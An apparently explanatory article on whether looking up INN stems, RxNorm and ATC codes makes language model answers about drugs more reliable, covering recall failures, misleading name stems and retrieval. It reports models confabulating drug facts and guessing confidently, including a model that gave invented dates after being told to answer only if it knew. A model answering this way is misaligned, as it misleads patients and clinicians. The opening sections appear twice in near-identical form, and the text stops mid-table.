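# Drug Terminologies versus Model Memory: Does Looking Up INN Stems, RxNorm and ATC Make Language Model Answers More Reliable?

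## Recall from memory, lookup, and the kinds of error they produce

A drug terminology is a maintained list of medicines that gives each one a standard name or code and records how it relates to the others. The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees international nonproprietary names (INNs), the generic names whose shared endings, or class stems, mark a drug's family. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives each drug concept an identifier, and the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), maintained for WHO, places drugs in a tree of classes. A large language model learns pharmacology from its training text, so it can answer questions about medicines without consulting a list. Whether looking up a terminology makes its answers more reliable depends partly on which kind of error is counted.

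### One question, three routes

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, "Is antazoline effective for treating allergic conjunctivitis?" This condition is an allergic inflammation of the eye's surface. Antazoline is an old antihistamine, a drug that blocks histamine, which causes much of the itching. The model's answer described antazoline as an α-adrenergic agonist, a drug that narrows blood vessels, and concluded that it might reduce redness without treating the allergy. That mechanism belongs to naphazoline, a different drug with a similar name.

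A model can answer by parametric recall (also called closed-book answering), which means producing facts, without consulting a source, from what its weights retain from training. If the model had learned this drug well in training, it would have answered "antihistamine".

A model can also infer the answer from the end of a drug's name. In the ATC index, the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology lists naphazoline, tetryzoline, xylometazoline and oxymetazoline as decongestants. Someone who knew those four would sensibly guess that antazoline is a fifth, and would be wrong. Such an inference is a shortcut because it relies on a surface clue that is often right instead of knowledge of the drug. Recall and shortcuts are hard to tell apart from the outside because they usually give the same answer. For amoxicillin, for example, both lead to "antibiotic".

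The remaining option is to look antazoline up. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology gives it the code R01AC04, in a group for antiallergic agents, separate from the decongestants. The Irish Health Products Regulatory Authority's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025) for Otrivine-Antistin eye drops describes antazoline as an H1 histamine receptor blocker and the drops as a treatment for redness and swelling from allergic conjunctivitis. This establishes antazoline's mechanism but not whether antazoline alone relieves those symptoms, because the drops also contain xylometazoline, a vessel-narrowing drug of the kind OLMo-3 described. The product's own ATC code, S01GA53, is in the decongestant branch, so a program that retrieved only that code would give antazoline the same wrong class as the model did.

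### How a model holds a fact, and fails to produce it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal of pharmacology, but not as a table with a row for antazoline and a column for its mechanism. To answer a question, the model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. No step checks the text against an outside source.

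A model can have a fact stored in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (from subject to object and back). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking", the extra computation some models do before they answer, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

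Rarity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 points for rare facts and about 11 for popular ones. These are encyclopedia facts, and a detail from an obscure drug label may well never have been encoded, so the 95–98% encoding rate should not be assumed to hold for pharmacology without a test.

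Facts that follow no pattern are harder still. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. Spelling has regularities that a model can learn; a birthday has none, and a single mention in the training text is thin evidence. They treat the model as a classifier that must sort true statements from false ones in an even mixture, and prove a lower bound on the errors it will generate:

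err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("iiv" for "is it valid") is the share of statements it would misclassify as valid or erroneous. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, roughly 1 to 364 for a birthday, and δ measures miscalibration, which they expect to be small after the first stage of training. When there is no pattern to learn, the model classifies statements little better than chance, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

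Many drug names are rare enough for this to matter. Mo and colleagues counted how often 653 drug names appear in OLMo-3's training text. Of these, 28 appeared more than a million times, 122 fewer than a hundred times, and 37 never. In their multiple-choice test, the model relied somewhat more on the ending when the name was rarer, but the correlation was weak (−0.21) and disappeared with open-ended questions. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), adds that a model often needs disproportionately more data to learn a rare fact than a common one. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare entities, describes models mixing up rare facts with more popular ones in their weights, which fits what happened with antazoline.

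### Facts that go out of date

Facts a model has memorized can also go out of date, and Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tried to measure this problem in *Facts Fade Fast*. They took the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence that are often updated, and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. This gave 16,501 questions across medicine. For 512 of them, a later edition of the review had changed the verdict, and two annotators checked all of these by hand. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

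The team put the questions, with no other material, to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 13B, and the medical models PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B. On the changed questions, 32–41% of answers matched the superseded verdict. I would not give that figure much weight, because a program picking among three verdicts at random would match the superseded one a third of the time, and Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the current verdicts more often than the old ones.

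## Recall from memory, lookup, and the kinds of error they produce

A drug terminology is a maintained list of medicines that gives each one a standard name or code and records how it relates to the others. The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees international nonproprietary names (INNs), the generic names whose shared endings, or class stems, mark a drug's family. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives each drug concept an identifier. The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), which a Norwegian centre maintains for WHO, places drugs in a tree of classes. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns pharmacology from its training text and can answer questions about medicines without consulting a terminology. Whether consulting one makes its answers more reliable depends partly on which kind of error is being counted.

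### One question, three routes

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, "Is antazoline effective for treating allergic conjunctivitis?" Allergic conjunctivitis is an allergic inflammation of the eye's surface, and antazoline is an old antihistamine that blocks histamine, the substance behind much of the itching. The model's answer instead described antazoline as an α-adrenergic agonist, a drug that narrows blood vessels, and concluded that it might reduce redness without treating the allergy. That mechanism belongs to naphazoline, a different drug with a similar name.

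A model can answer by parametric recall (also called closed-book answering), which means using what training left in its weights without consulting a source. If the model had learned this drug firmly in training, it would have answered "antihistamine".

A model can also infer a drug's class from the end of its name. In the ATC index, the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology lists naphazoline, tetryzoline, xylometazoline and oxymetazoline as decongestants. Someone who knew those four and then saw "antazoline" would reasonably but wrongly guess that it is also a decongestant. Such an inference is a shortcut because it relies on a surface clue that often gives the right answer, rather than on knowledge of the drug. Recall and shortcuts are hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone because they usually agree. For example, both lead to the answer "antibiotic" for amoxicillin.

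The remaining option is to look antazoline up. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology gives it the code R01AC04, in a group for antiallergic agents, separate from the decongestants. The Irish Health Products Regulatory Authority's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2025) for Otrivine-Antistin eye drops lists antazoline as an H1 histamine receptor blocker and the drops as a treatment for redness and swelling from allergic conjunctivitis. This establishes antazoline's mechanism, but the drops also contain xylometazoline, a vessel-narrowing drug of the sort OLMo-3 described, so the record supports this use for the mixture and doesn't show whether antazoline would work alone. The ATC code for the drops, S01GA53, is in the decongestant branch, so a program that fetched only that code would return the same wrong class as the model.

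### How a model holds a fact, and fails to produce it

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of pharmacology, but not as a table with a row for antazoline and a column for its mechanism. To answer a question, the model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without checking the text against any outside source.

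A model can have a fact encoded in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two from subject to object and two from object to subject, each in two wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking" (extra computation some models do before they answer), they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

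Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised the rare figure by about 20 points and the popular one by about 11. These are encyclopedia facts, and a detail from an obscure drug label may well never have been encoded, so the 95–98% encoding rate should not be applied to pharmacology without a test.

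Facts that follow no pattern are harder still. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. Spelling has regularities that a model can learn; a birthday has none, and a single mention in the training text is thin evidence. They treat the model as a classifier that must sort true statements from false ones in an even mixture, and prove a lower bound on the errors it will generate:

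err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("iiv" for "is it valid") is the share of statements it would misclassify as valid or erroneous. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, roughly 1 to 364 for a birthday, and δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after the first stage of training. When there is no pattern to learn, the model classifies statements little better than chance, so err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at that stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

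Many drug names are rare enough for this to matter. Mo and colleagues counted how often 653 of them appeared in OLMo-3's training text. Of these, 28 appeared at least a million times and 122 fewer than a hundred times, including 37 that never appeared. In their multiple-choice test, the model relied somewhat more on the ending when the name was rarer, though the correlation was weak (−0.21) and nearly disappeared with open-ended questions. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data than learning a common one. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare entities, describes models mixing up rare facts with more popular ones in their weights, which fairly describes what happened with antazoline.

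### Facts that go out of date

Remembered facts can also go out of date, and Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tried to measure this in *Facts Fade Fast*. They used the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence that often go through several editions. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information, which produced 16,501 questions across medicine. A later edition had changed the verdict for 512 of them, and two annotators checked those by hand. For instance, reviewers could not tell in 2011 whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little.

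The team put the questions, with no other material, to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 24B, Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 13B, and the medical models PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B. On the changed questions, 32–41% of answers matched the superseded verdict. This is weaker evidence that the models recalled outdated verdicts than it looks, because random choice among the three verdicts would match the superseded one a third of the time, and Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the current verdicts more often than the old ones.

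The trend by year is more convincing. Averaged over five of the models, scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training text ran into 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that begins years before it. Repetition probably explains it. In OLMo 2's open training text, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones, because people have had longer to repeat them online.

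Asked whether probiotics lower the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very preterm babies, Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review exists and did strongly favour probiotics, but the 2023 edition called for further large trials, and its verdict is "not enough information". All eight models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, and newer training text may have corrected this particular answer. But any model's weights stop changing when its training stops, and reviews continue to be updated after that.

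### Why the wording is equally confident

Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages of training mostly teach models to guess rather than hold back when they have little to go on, because standard tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so developers who select for test scores select for guessing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, instructing it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers repeated their argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Human graders add to the pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models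 trained on their ratings inherit the preference.

Mo and colleagues examined open-ended answers that treated a drug name as a real medicine and counted how many expressed any doubt. They had invented some of the names by joining a meaningless beginning to a genuine drug ending. OLMo-3 hedged in 28.3% of its answers about real drugs and 27.1% of those about invented ones, while Gemini 3 Flash hedged in 5.0% of its answers about real drugs and 1.8% of those about invented ones. Hedging therefore did not help distinguish real drugs from invented ones in OLMo-3's answers, and it was slightly misleading in Gemini's because it was more common for real drugs.

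A confabulation is a fluent statement or code that a model makes up and presents as known; most researchers call it a "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai paper, stresses that models can avoid such errors by abstaining. That is true, but a model that abstains on a question about antazoline doesn't help the person with itchy eyes who asked it.

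### Two ways to look something up

Grounding means tying an answer to a record or passage that someone can check. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches outside material and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. *Retrieval augmented generation in dentistry* (Firoozi, Adabdokht and Lai, 2026) describes the process, which also applies well outside dentistry. To build the index, software cuts the reference documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. The system then scores the chunks against each query by matching keywords or comparing embeddings. Many systems do both and then re-rank the results. The best chunks go into the prompt with an instruction to base the answer on them.

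The model can only use what the search finds. Keyword matching misses synonyms. Embedding search handles them but can misplace rare technical terms if it was trained on little text from the field. Antazoline may be one such term, because passages about naphazoline eye drops are close to it in meaning. Even crude retrieval can help, though. Vladika and colleagues took the first PubMed result for each of their 512 changed questions and pasted its abstract into the prompt. Scores for all five models tested rose, by between 3.2 points (DeepSeek-V3) and 16.2 points (Qwen 2.5), but no model scored above 42.2 out of 100.

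In a tool call, the model writes a request to an outside program, the program runs it, and the model uses the reply in its answer. If the program is a search engine, this differs little from RAG. A database can instead return a single match or nothing. The National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString* function, for example, takes a drug name and returns its RxNorm identifier, or RxCUI. An exact search for "Lipitor 10 mg Tab" returns nothing, because no entry has exactly those characters. A normalized search, which ignores word order and punctuation and expands abbreviations, returns one identifier, 617314. The number is unrelated to the words in the name, which makes it a poor candidate for recall. An approximate search returns several candidates, best guess first, so it ranks results as a search engine does.

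Exact lookup is valuable because it can return no result, and a system can act on that. A ranked search normally returns its top passages even when they are poor matches. An identifier still leaves most of the original question unanswered, since 617314 identifies a product but doesn't show whether it works. The model also writes both the query and the final answer. If it queries naphazoline by mistake, the database will return an accurate record for the wrong drug.

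### Four errors

Most studies report "accuracy" or "hallucination rate", and both terms lump together mistakes that need different checks.

| Error | What it would look like for antazoline | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A code that does not exist | R01AC12, in a group whose numbers run from 01 to 08 and then jump to 51 | Any lookup of the code |
| A real code for the wrong thing | S01GA01, which is naphazoline | Comparing the code's entry with the drug in question |
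| A true fact about the wrong drug | "Narrows blood vessels" | A source about antazoline itself |
| A false fact | "Treats congestive glaucoma" | Current evidence on the claim |

A code can be wrong in subtler ways than those in the table. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology also gives antazoline the code R06AX05, which covers systemic use, by mouth or injection. A nasal spray labelled R06AX05 would have a real code for the right drug but the wrong route of administration.

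Both factual errors in the table come from the OLMo-3 answer. Congestive glaucoma is an old name for the acute, narrow-angle kind, and the Health Products Regulatory Authority lists narrow-angle glaucoma as a reason not to use the Otrivine-Antistin drops. The misplaced fact is harder to catch, because a search for eye drops that narrow blood vessels will turn up plenty of sound support, all of it about other drugs. Misplaced facts are also common. Mo and colleagues traced the claims in 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. In 22 answers every claim belonged to some real drug, 33 mixed such claims with made-up ones, and in 15 nothing could be traced. An outdated verdict, like Mistral's on probiotics, counts as a false fact even though the evidence once supported it.

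The question is therefore whether giving a model a record lowers the rate of each of these errors, and for which models, since most studies tested systems older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The evidence includes experiments with invented and swapped drug names, measurements of how much an answer depends on a name's ending, tests that require a code, and drug questions asked with and without a source. It also includes expert evaluations, pooled reviews, cases where the record is missing or contradicts the model, and systems running on real medication records.

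## What drug names, RxNorm and ATC record, and where they mislead

A lookup can correct a model only on what the record covers, and these systems cover different things because their makers built them for different purposes. WHO created INNs to give each substance one name that pharmacists in any country could use. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) built RxNorm so that computers in hospitals and pharmacies could recognise each other's drug entries, and the Norwegian centre behind ATC wanted to compare how much of each kind of drug countries consume.

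### How a substance gets its generic name

The World Health Assembly created the INN system in 1950, and WHO published the first list of names in 1953. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, each INN identifies one well-defined substance, which in practice means one that a chemical name or formula can specify. The programme does not name mixtures, herbal remedies, homeopathic products, or old drugs with established names, such as morphine and codeine.

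An INN normally covers only the active part of a molecule. If a company sells that part as a salt, the company adds the salt's name, so oxacillin is an INN and oxacillin sodium is a "modified" INN. A few older INNs already include the salt. WHO published levothyroxine sodium as the INN, so plain levothyroxine is the modified name. A program that looks for exact name matches will report levothyroxine, a common thyroid drug, as missing from the list unless it allows for this.

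The manufacturer or inventor applies for an INN. In the United States, the company first agrees a name with the United States Adopted Names Council, according to *Why are drug names so long and complicated?*, by the pharmacist Cutler (2022). WHO staff check the suggested names against existing INNs and trade marks, and a panel of experts has to agree on one. WHO then publishes it as a proposed INN in its quarterly *WHO Drug Information* (WHO, 2024). Anyone may comment or object for four months. For example, Prescrire, an independent drug-information organisation in Paris, wrote to WHO about List 129 in November 2023 (Prescrire, 2023).

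If nobody objects, WHO publishes the name as a recommended INN and does not normally change it. "Recommended" applies only to the name. WHO's *INN Recommended List 91* (2024) includes a notice that a listing implies no recommendation to use the substance as a medicine. A listing therefore confirms that a drug exists, but not that it works or that anyone sells it.

WHO issues two proposed and two recommended lists a year and has published more than 8,000 names. At its 81st consultation, it had 244 requests for new names, 136 of them for biological substances such as antibodies. Some requests fail, but a model whose training text ended a year ago has probably missed a few hundred names. National names now match the INN with rare exceptions, but two of those exceptions, salbutamol and paracetamol, are among the most common drugs in the world. American pharmacists call them albuterol and acetaminophen.

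### What a reader can infer from a stem

A typical INN combines a class stem with a distinctive part that identifies the individual drug. Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, use the asthma drug montelukast as an example. The stem -ast marks drugs for asthma and allergy that do not act mainly as antihistamines, and the longer -lukast narrows this to drugs that block leukotriene receptors. The letters before the stem only distinguish montelukast from other drugs in that class. Stems can also come at the start of a name, like cef- in cefalexin, or anywhere in it, like vir, for antivirals, in efavirenz and maraviroc.

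WHO lists the stems in *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)*, known in the field as the stem book. The examples below come from the 2013 edition; newer editions appeared in 2018 and 2024. WHO describes a stem as defining a pharmacologically related group, but the relation differs from stem to stem. The stem -vaptan indicates a mechanism (blocking vasopressin receptors), -caine a use (local anaesthesia), and -crine a chemical skeleton (acridine). The drugs listed under -crine are as varied as the cancer drug amsacrine, the antimalarial mepacrine, and tacrine, which inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. WHO no longer formally acknowledges -crine, but the old names remain in use. For -anide and -arone, the 2013 edition gives a dash instead of a definition.

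So a stem supports only the inferences its definition allows, and even a precise definition doesn't determine what the drug is used for. Drugs whose names end in -afil inhibit the enzyme PDE5 and widen blood vessels, and Cutler points out that doctors prescribe them both for erectile dysfunction and for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

WHO's *Pre-stems* (2025) explains that the INN experts publish a candidate stem as a pre-stem, to learn of possible problems, before they adopt it. The March 2024 list, WHO's *Pre-stems* (2024), includes -xian for drugs that inhibit clotting factor XI and -glipron for drugs that activate the GLP-1 receptor, the target of semaglutide. It also says that drugs that destroy their target protein, instead of blocking it as older drugs did, take -deg- followed by the stem for the target. Bavdegalutamide therefore ends in -lutamide, the stem for non-steroid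 antiandrogens, and a reader who looks only at the ending will identify the target but mistake the mechanism.

Stems also fall out of use. WHO used -mab for monoclonal antibodies for decades, but in 2021 it replaced -mab in new names with several stems, including -tug for full-length antibodies with unmodified constant regions. Older antibodies kept their names, so a reader now needs to know both conventions. WHO is still revising its stems, and published the *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026) in February 2026.

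### Endings that mislead

The most useful feature of the stem book, for anyone judging whether a stem reliably indicates a drug's class, is that it lists exceptions. Under each stem, WHO separates the names that use the stem as defined from those that contain its letters but don't belong to the class and those that belong to the class but lack the stem.

WHO defines -azoline as "antihistaminics or local vasoconstrictors, antazoline derivatives", so antazoline, discussed in the previous section, is the drug the definition refers to rather than an exception. WHO then lists nineteen names, including antazoline, naphazoline, oxymetazoline and xylometazoline, without marking which are antihistamines and which are vasoconstrictors. Someone who knew the naming rule perfectly could only answer "an antihistamine or a decongestant" and would then have to look the drug up. WHO does note that the antibiotic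 cefazolin has no connection with the group despite its almost identical ending, and that tetryzoline belongs to the group although it is spelled with a y where the stem has an a.

The stems -prazole and -piprazole conflict because every name ending in -piprazole also ends in "prazole". WHO defines -prazole as antiulcer drugs, such as omeprazole, and -piprazole as psychotropics, such as the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The stem book lists 21 names under -prazole and nine under -piprazole, so a reader who looks only at the last seven letters will misclassify nine of the 30 as antiulcer drugs. WHO discourages further use of -piprazole because of the conflict, but this doesn't change the nine existing names.

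"Statin" is an everyday word for cholesterol drugs, but -statin is not a stem in WHO's system. The stem -stat- marks enzyme inhibitors of any kind, and the narrower stem -vastatin marks drugs that lower cholesterol by inhibiting HMG-CoA reductase. Cilastatin has the -stat- stem because it inhibits an enzyme in the kidney, and it is not a cholesterol drug. WHO's entry for -stat- lists nystatin, an antifungal, as a name that contains the letters but does not use the stem.

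The name of salbutamol, one of the most widely used inhaler drugs, suggests the wrong class. It begins with sal, the stem for salicylic acid derivatives such as aspirin, but WHO lists it under that stem as a non-member. It is a bronchodilator, and WHO lists it as a member of the -terol group even though its name lacks that stem.

Stems also mislead professionals. The stem -tide covers peptides in general, and WHO's list under it includes octreotide, a drug for gastrointestinal bleeding and tumours, and the antiviral enfuvirtide. Cutler nonetheless writes that the -tide ending in the generic names of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes helps health workers identify the class. The stem for GLP-1 drugs is -glutide, but exenatide, Cutler's first example, doesn't have it.

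A program could avoid some of these errors by always taking the longest stem that fits. This rule would place aripiprazole among the psychotropics and riodipine among the calcium channel blockers. Bryan and colleagues point out that a reader could mistake riodipine's ending for the -pine of tricyclic compounds. The rule would still misclassify nystatin as an enzyme inhibitor, and no spelling rule can classify antazoline.

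Bryan and colleagues estimated that "up to 40%" of INNs may lack a correct stem. They digitised all 7,987 INNs that WHO had recommended up to August 2012 and drew a random sample of 71 from the 7,111 that were single words. Only 43 of the 71 appeared in the stem book as proper uses of a stem. The other 28 were missing from the book or appeared as names without the preferred stem. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 51%. Many of those 28 drugs may also have had no established class to name, so the figure reflects how often a stem is unavailable as a guide to a drug's class more than how often it misleads.

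Of the 43 names with proper stems, 20 (47%) had at least one feature that could confuse a reader, such as an unpredictable order of parts or a stem spelled almost the same as an unrelated one. For instance, -fenin marks diagnostic agents and -fenine marks painkillers. The researchers apply that rate to all single-word INNs and estimate that 3,308 are problematic, though they call their extrapolations conjectural. This estimate is too high because the rate came only from names with proper stems.

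### Names that look alike

A name can also mislead by resembling another name. Bryan and colleagues cite an estimate that look-alike and sound-alike names account for about one in four medication errors in the United States. They describe an infant with cystinosis, a kidney disease, who should have received mercaptamine. The family doctor instead prescribed mercaptopurine, which suppresses the bone marrow, and after a month the infant's blood counts had fallen severely. The infant recovered.

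The team measured resemblance by Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Turning mercaptopurine into mercaptamine takes four edits, replacing o with a and p with m, then deleting u and r. Antazoline and naphazoline are three edits apart. The team compared each of the 71 sampled names with all 7,111 single-word names, a total of 504,881 comparisons, and found 1,463 pairs four or fewer edits apart.

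| Edits apart | Pairs | Share with a common stem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | alverine, salverine |
| 2 | 19 | 84.2% | peplomycin, peliomycin |
| 3 | 240 | 62.9% | pelubiprofen, flurbiprofen |
| 4 | 1,202 | 25.7% | pibutidine, sufotidine |

The closer two names are in spelling, the more likely they are to share a stem. This is partly because two names that share seven letters by design have few left to differ in, which is why siplizumab is two edits from both ruplizumab and teplizumab. Bryan and colleagues want to expose this as a problem. WHO's first principle is that names should be distinctive in sound and spelling, and its second is that related drugs should show their relation, so every shared stem that serves the second principle makes names less distinctive. Fifteen of the 71 names were within two edits of another INN.

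Confusing two drugs with similar names is often less harmful when they belong to the same class. Bryan and colleagues measured spelling in English only and did not count actual mix-ups. They also doubt that stems help clinicians much in daily work, where they think most people memorise whole words.

### RxNorm: from an ingredient to a box on a shelf

A prescription is for a product with a strength and a form. RxNorm has entries for such products, but the INN system doesn't. RxNorm is organized by concept, which NLM defines as a collection of synonyms at a given level of abstraction. If one hospital system writes a tablet's name in full and another abbreviates it, both strings belong to the same concept and share one identifier, the RxCUI. NLM also records each string's source and the code that source gave it.

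The "level of abstraction" matters, because fluoxetine the substance and a fluoxetine capsule are different concepts with different numbers. The main kinds of entry, using fluoxetine, an antidepressant, where it fits, are these:

| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Ingredient | fluoxetine |
| Precise ingredient, usually a salt | fluoxetine hydrochloride |
| Multiple ingredients | fluoxetine / olanzapine |
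| Brand name | Prozac |
| Dose form | oral capsule |
| Clinical drug | fluoxetine 20 mg oral capsule |
| Branded drug | the same capsule sold as Prozac |
| Pack | Z-Pak, a course of azithromycin tablets |

NLM (2018) models a prescribable drug as an ingredient, a strength and a dose form. It added packs for medicines that do not fit this pattern, such as contraceptives, whose packs may hold tablets of several strengths.

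Links between RxNorm entries let a program trace a packaged drug to its ingredients. According to NLM's *RxNorm Frequently Asked Questions*, the program sends the National Drug Code, the number on a US medicine package, to one function and receives the product's RxCUI. It then sends the RxCUI to another function and receives the ingredients. Both steps are table lookups that don't involve reading drug names. The reverse lookup, from an ingredient to every product that contains it, works just as well.

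RxNorm's entries come from other vocabularies. NLM's *RxNorm Technical Documentation* lists these sources, which include the drug file of the Veterans Health Administration, the naming list of the US Pharmacopeia and part of SNOMED CT. NLM issues a full release every month, and the sources can change. The Medical Subject Headings, NLM's own indexing vocabulary, last appeared in the release of October 2, 2023. Identifiers are more stable because NLM never reuses an RxCUI, though in exceptional cases it remaps, splits or archives one. A model may therefore give an RxCUI it learned in training that NLM has since retired, but NLM will not have reassigned that number to an unrelated drug.

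For text that matches no entry exactly, NLM offers the approximate search described in the previous section, which gives each candidate RxCUI a score. The score ranks the candidates for that query but is not the probability that the top candidate is the right drug, so a system that takes the first result without a threshold cannot tell a similar but wrong candidate from a correct one.

Approximate matching can go wrong when drug names look alike. If a clerk types "seplizumab", spelling alone cannot show which drug was meant, because the name is one edit from both siplizumab and teplizumab. Now suppose the clerk correctly types "siplizumab", an experimental antibody, but the list includes teplizumab, which delays type 1 diabetes, and not siplizumab. The search may well return teplizumab near the top, where it looks like a plausible correction. Approximate matching is useful for misspelled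 names of drugs that are on the list, but it is a poor way to find out whether a drug exists.

RxNorm describes the US market, so whether it lists a drug depends largely on the country where the drug is sold. The Irish eye drops from the previous section combine antazoline with xylometazoline. The Drugs.com page *Antazoline (Ingredient)* lists only one US product that contains antazoline, Vasocon-A, which combines the two drugs that OLMo-3 confused, antazoline and naphazoline. A model that looked up the Irish product in a US list could therefore find the ingredient but not the product.

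### ATC: one substance, several codes

ATC sorts drugs by the part of the body they act on, then by what they treat and by their chemistry. The Norwegian centre adds substances at the request of companies, regulators and researchers and issues a new index each January. Chen, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments*, counted 6,807 codes in July 2024, 6,428 of them on the two lowest levels.

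A full code has seven characters that spell out five levels. Chen and colleagues decode metformin, the common diabetes drug, whose code is A10BA02:

| Characters | Code so far | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Alimentary tract and metabolism, one of 14 main groups |
| 10 | A10 | Drugs for diabetes |
| B | A10B | Drugs that lower blood glucose |
| A | A10BA | Biguanides, a chemical family |
| 02 | A10BA02 | Metformin |

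Because of this structure, a partly wrong ATC code is still informative. A model that gives A10BA01 has the organ system, disease and chemical family right, but the last digit is wrong. The code refers to phenformin, which the United States took off the market in the 1970s because it could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Nothing about A10BA01 looks wrong, because ATC codes and RxCUIs have no check digit, the extra digit that exposes many typing errors in SNOMED CT identifiers.

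An RxNorm ingredient has one identifier, but a substance can have several ATC codes because the code also depends on how people use the drug. Aspirin is N02BA01 as a painkiller, B01AC06 as a drug against blood clots, and A01AD05 for local treatment in the mouth. The page *Xylometazoline (Ingredient)* gives four codes for xylometazoline: R01AA07 in nasal products on its own, R01AB06 in nasal combinations, S01GA03 in eye products on its own, and S01GA53 in eye combinations. The question "What is the ATC code for aspirin?" therefore has no single right answer, and a test that accepts only one code will mark some correct answers wrong.

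A combination's code can also leave out an ingredient. The Irish eye drops are coded S01GA53, which names only the xylometazoline. The NHS Business Services Authority, which maintains a drug list for the UK's health service, gives the mixture the same code in its *Virtual Medicinal Product (VMP)* entry.

### Metformin in all three systems

Metformin is an easy case because its name, RxNorm entry and ATC code agree, though each records different information. WHO uses the stem -formin for drugs derived from phenformin that lower blood glucose, and this definition matches metformin's ATC group, A10BA. RxNorm lists the ingredient under RxCUI 6809, with links to tablets, strengths and brands such as Glucophage.

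| Question | INN | RxNorm | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the drug exist? | Yes, on WHO's list; the letters alone cannot show it | Yes | Yes |
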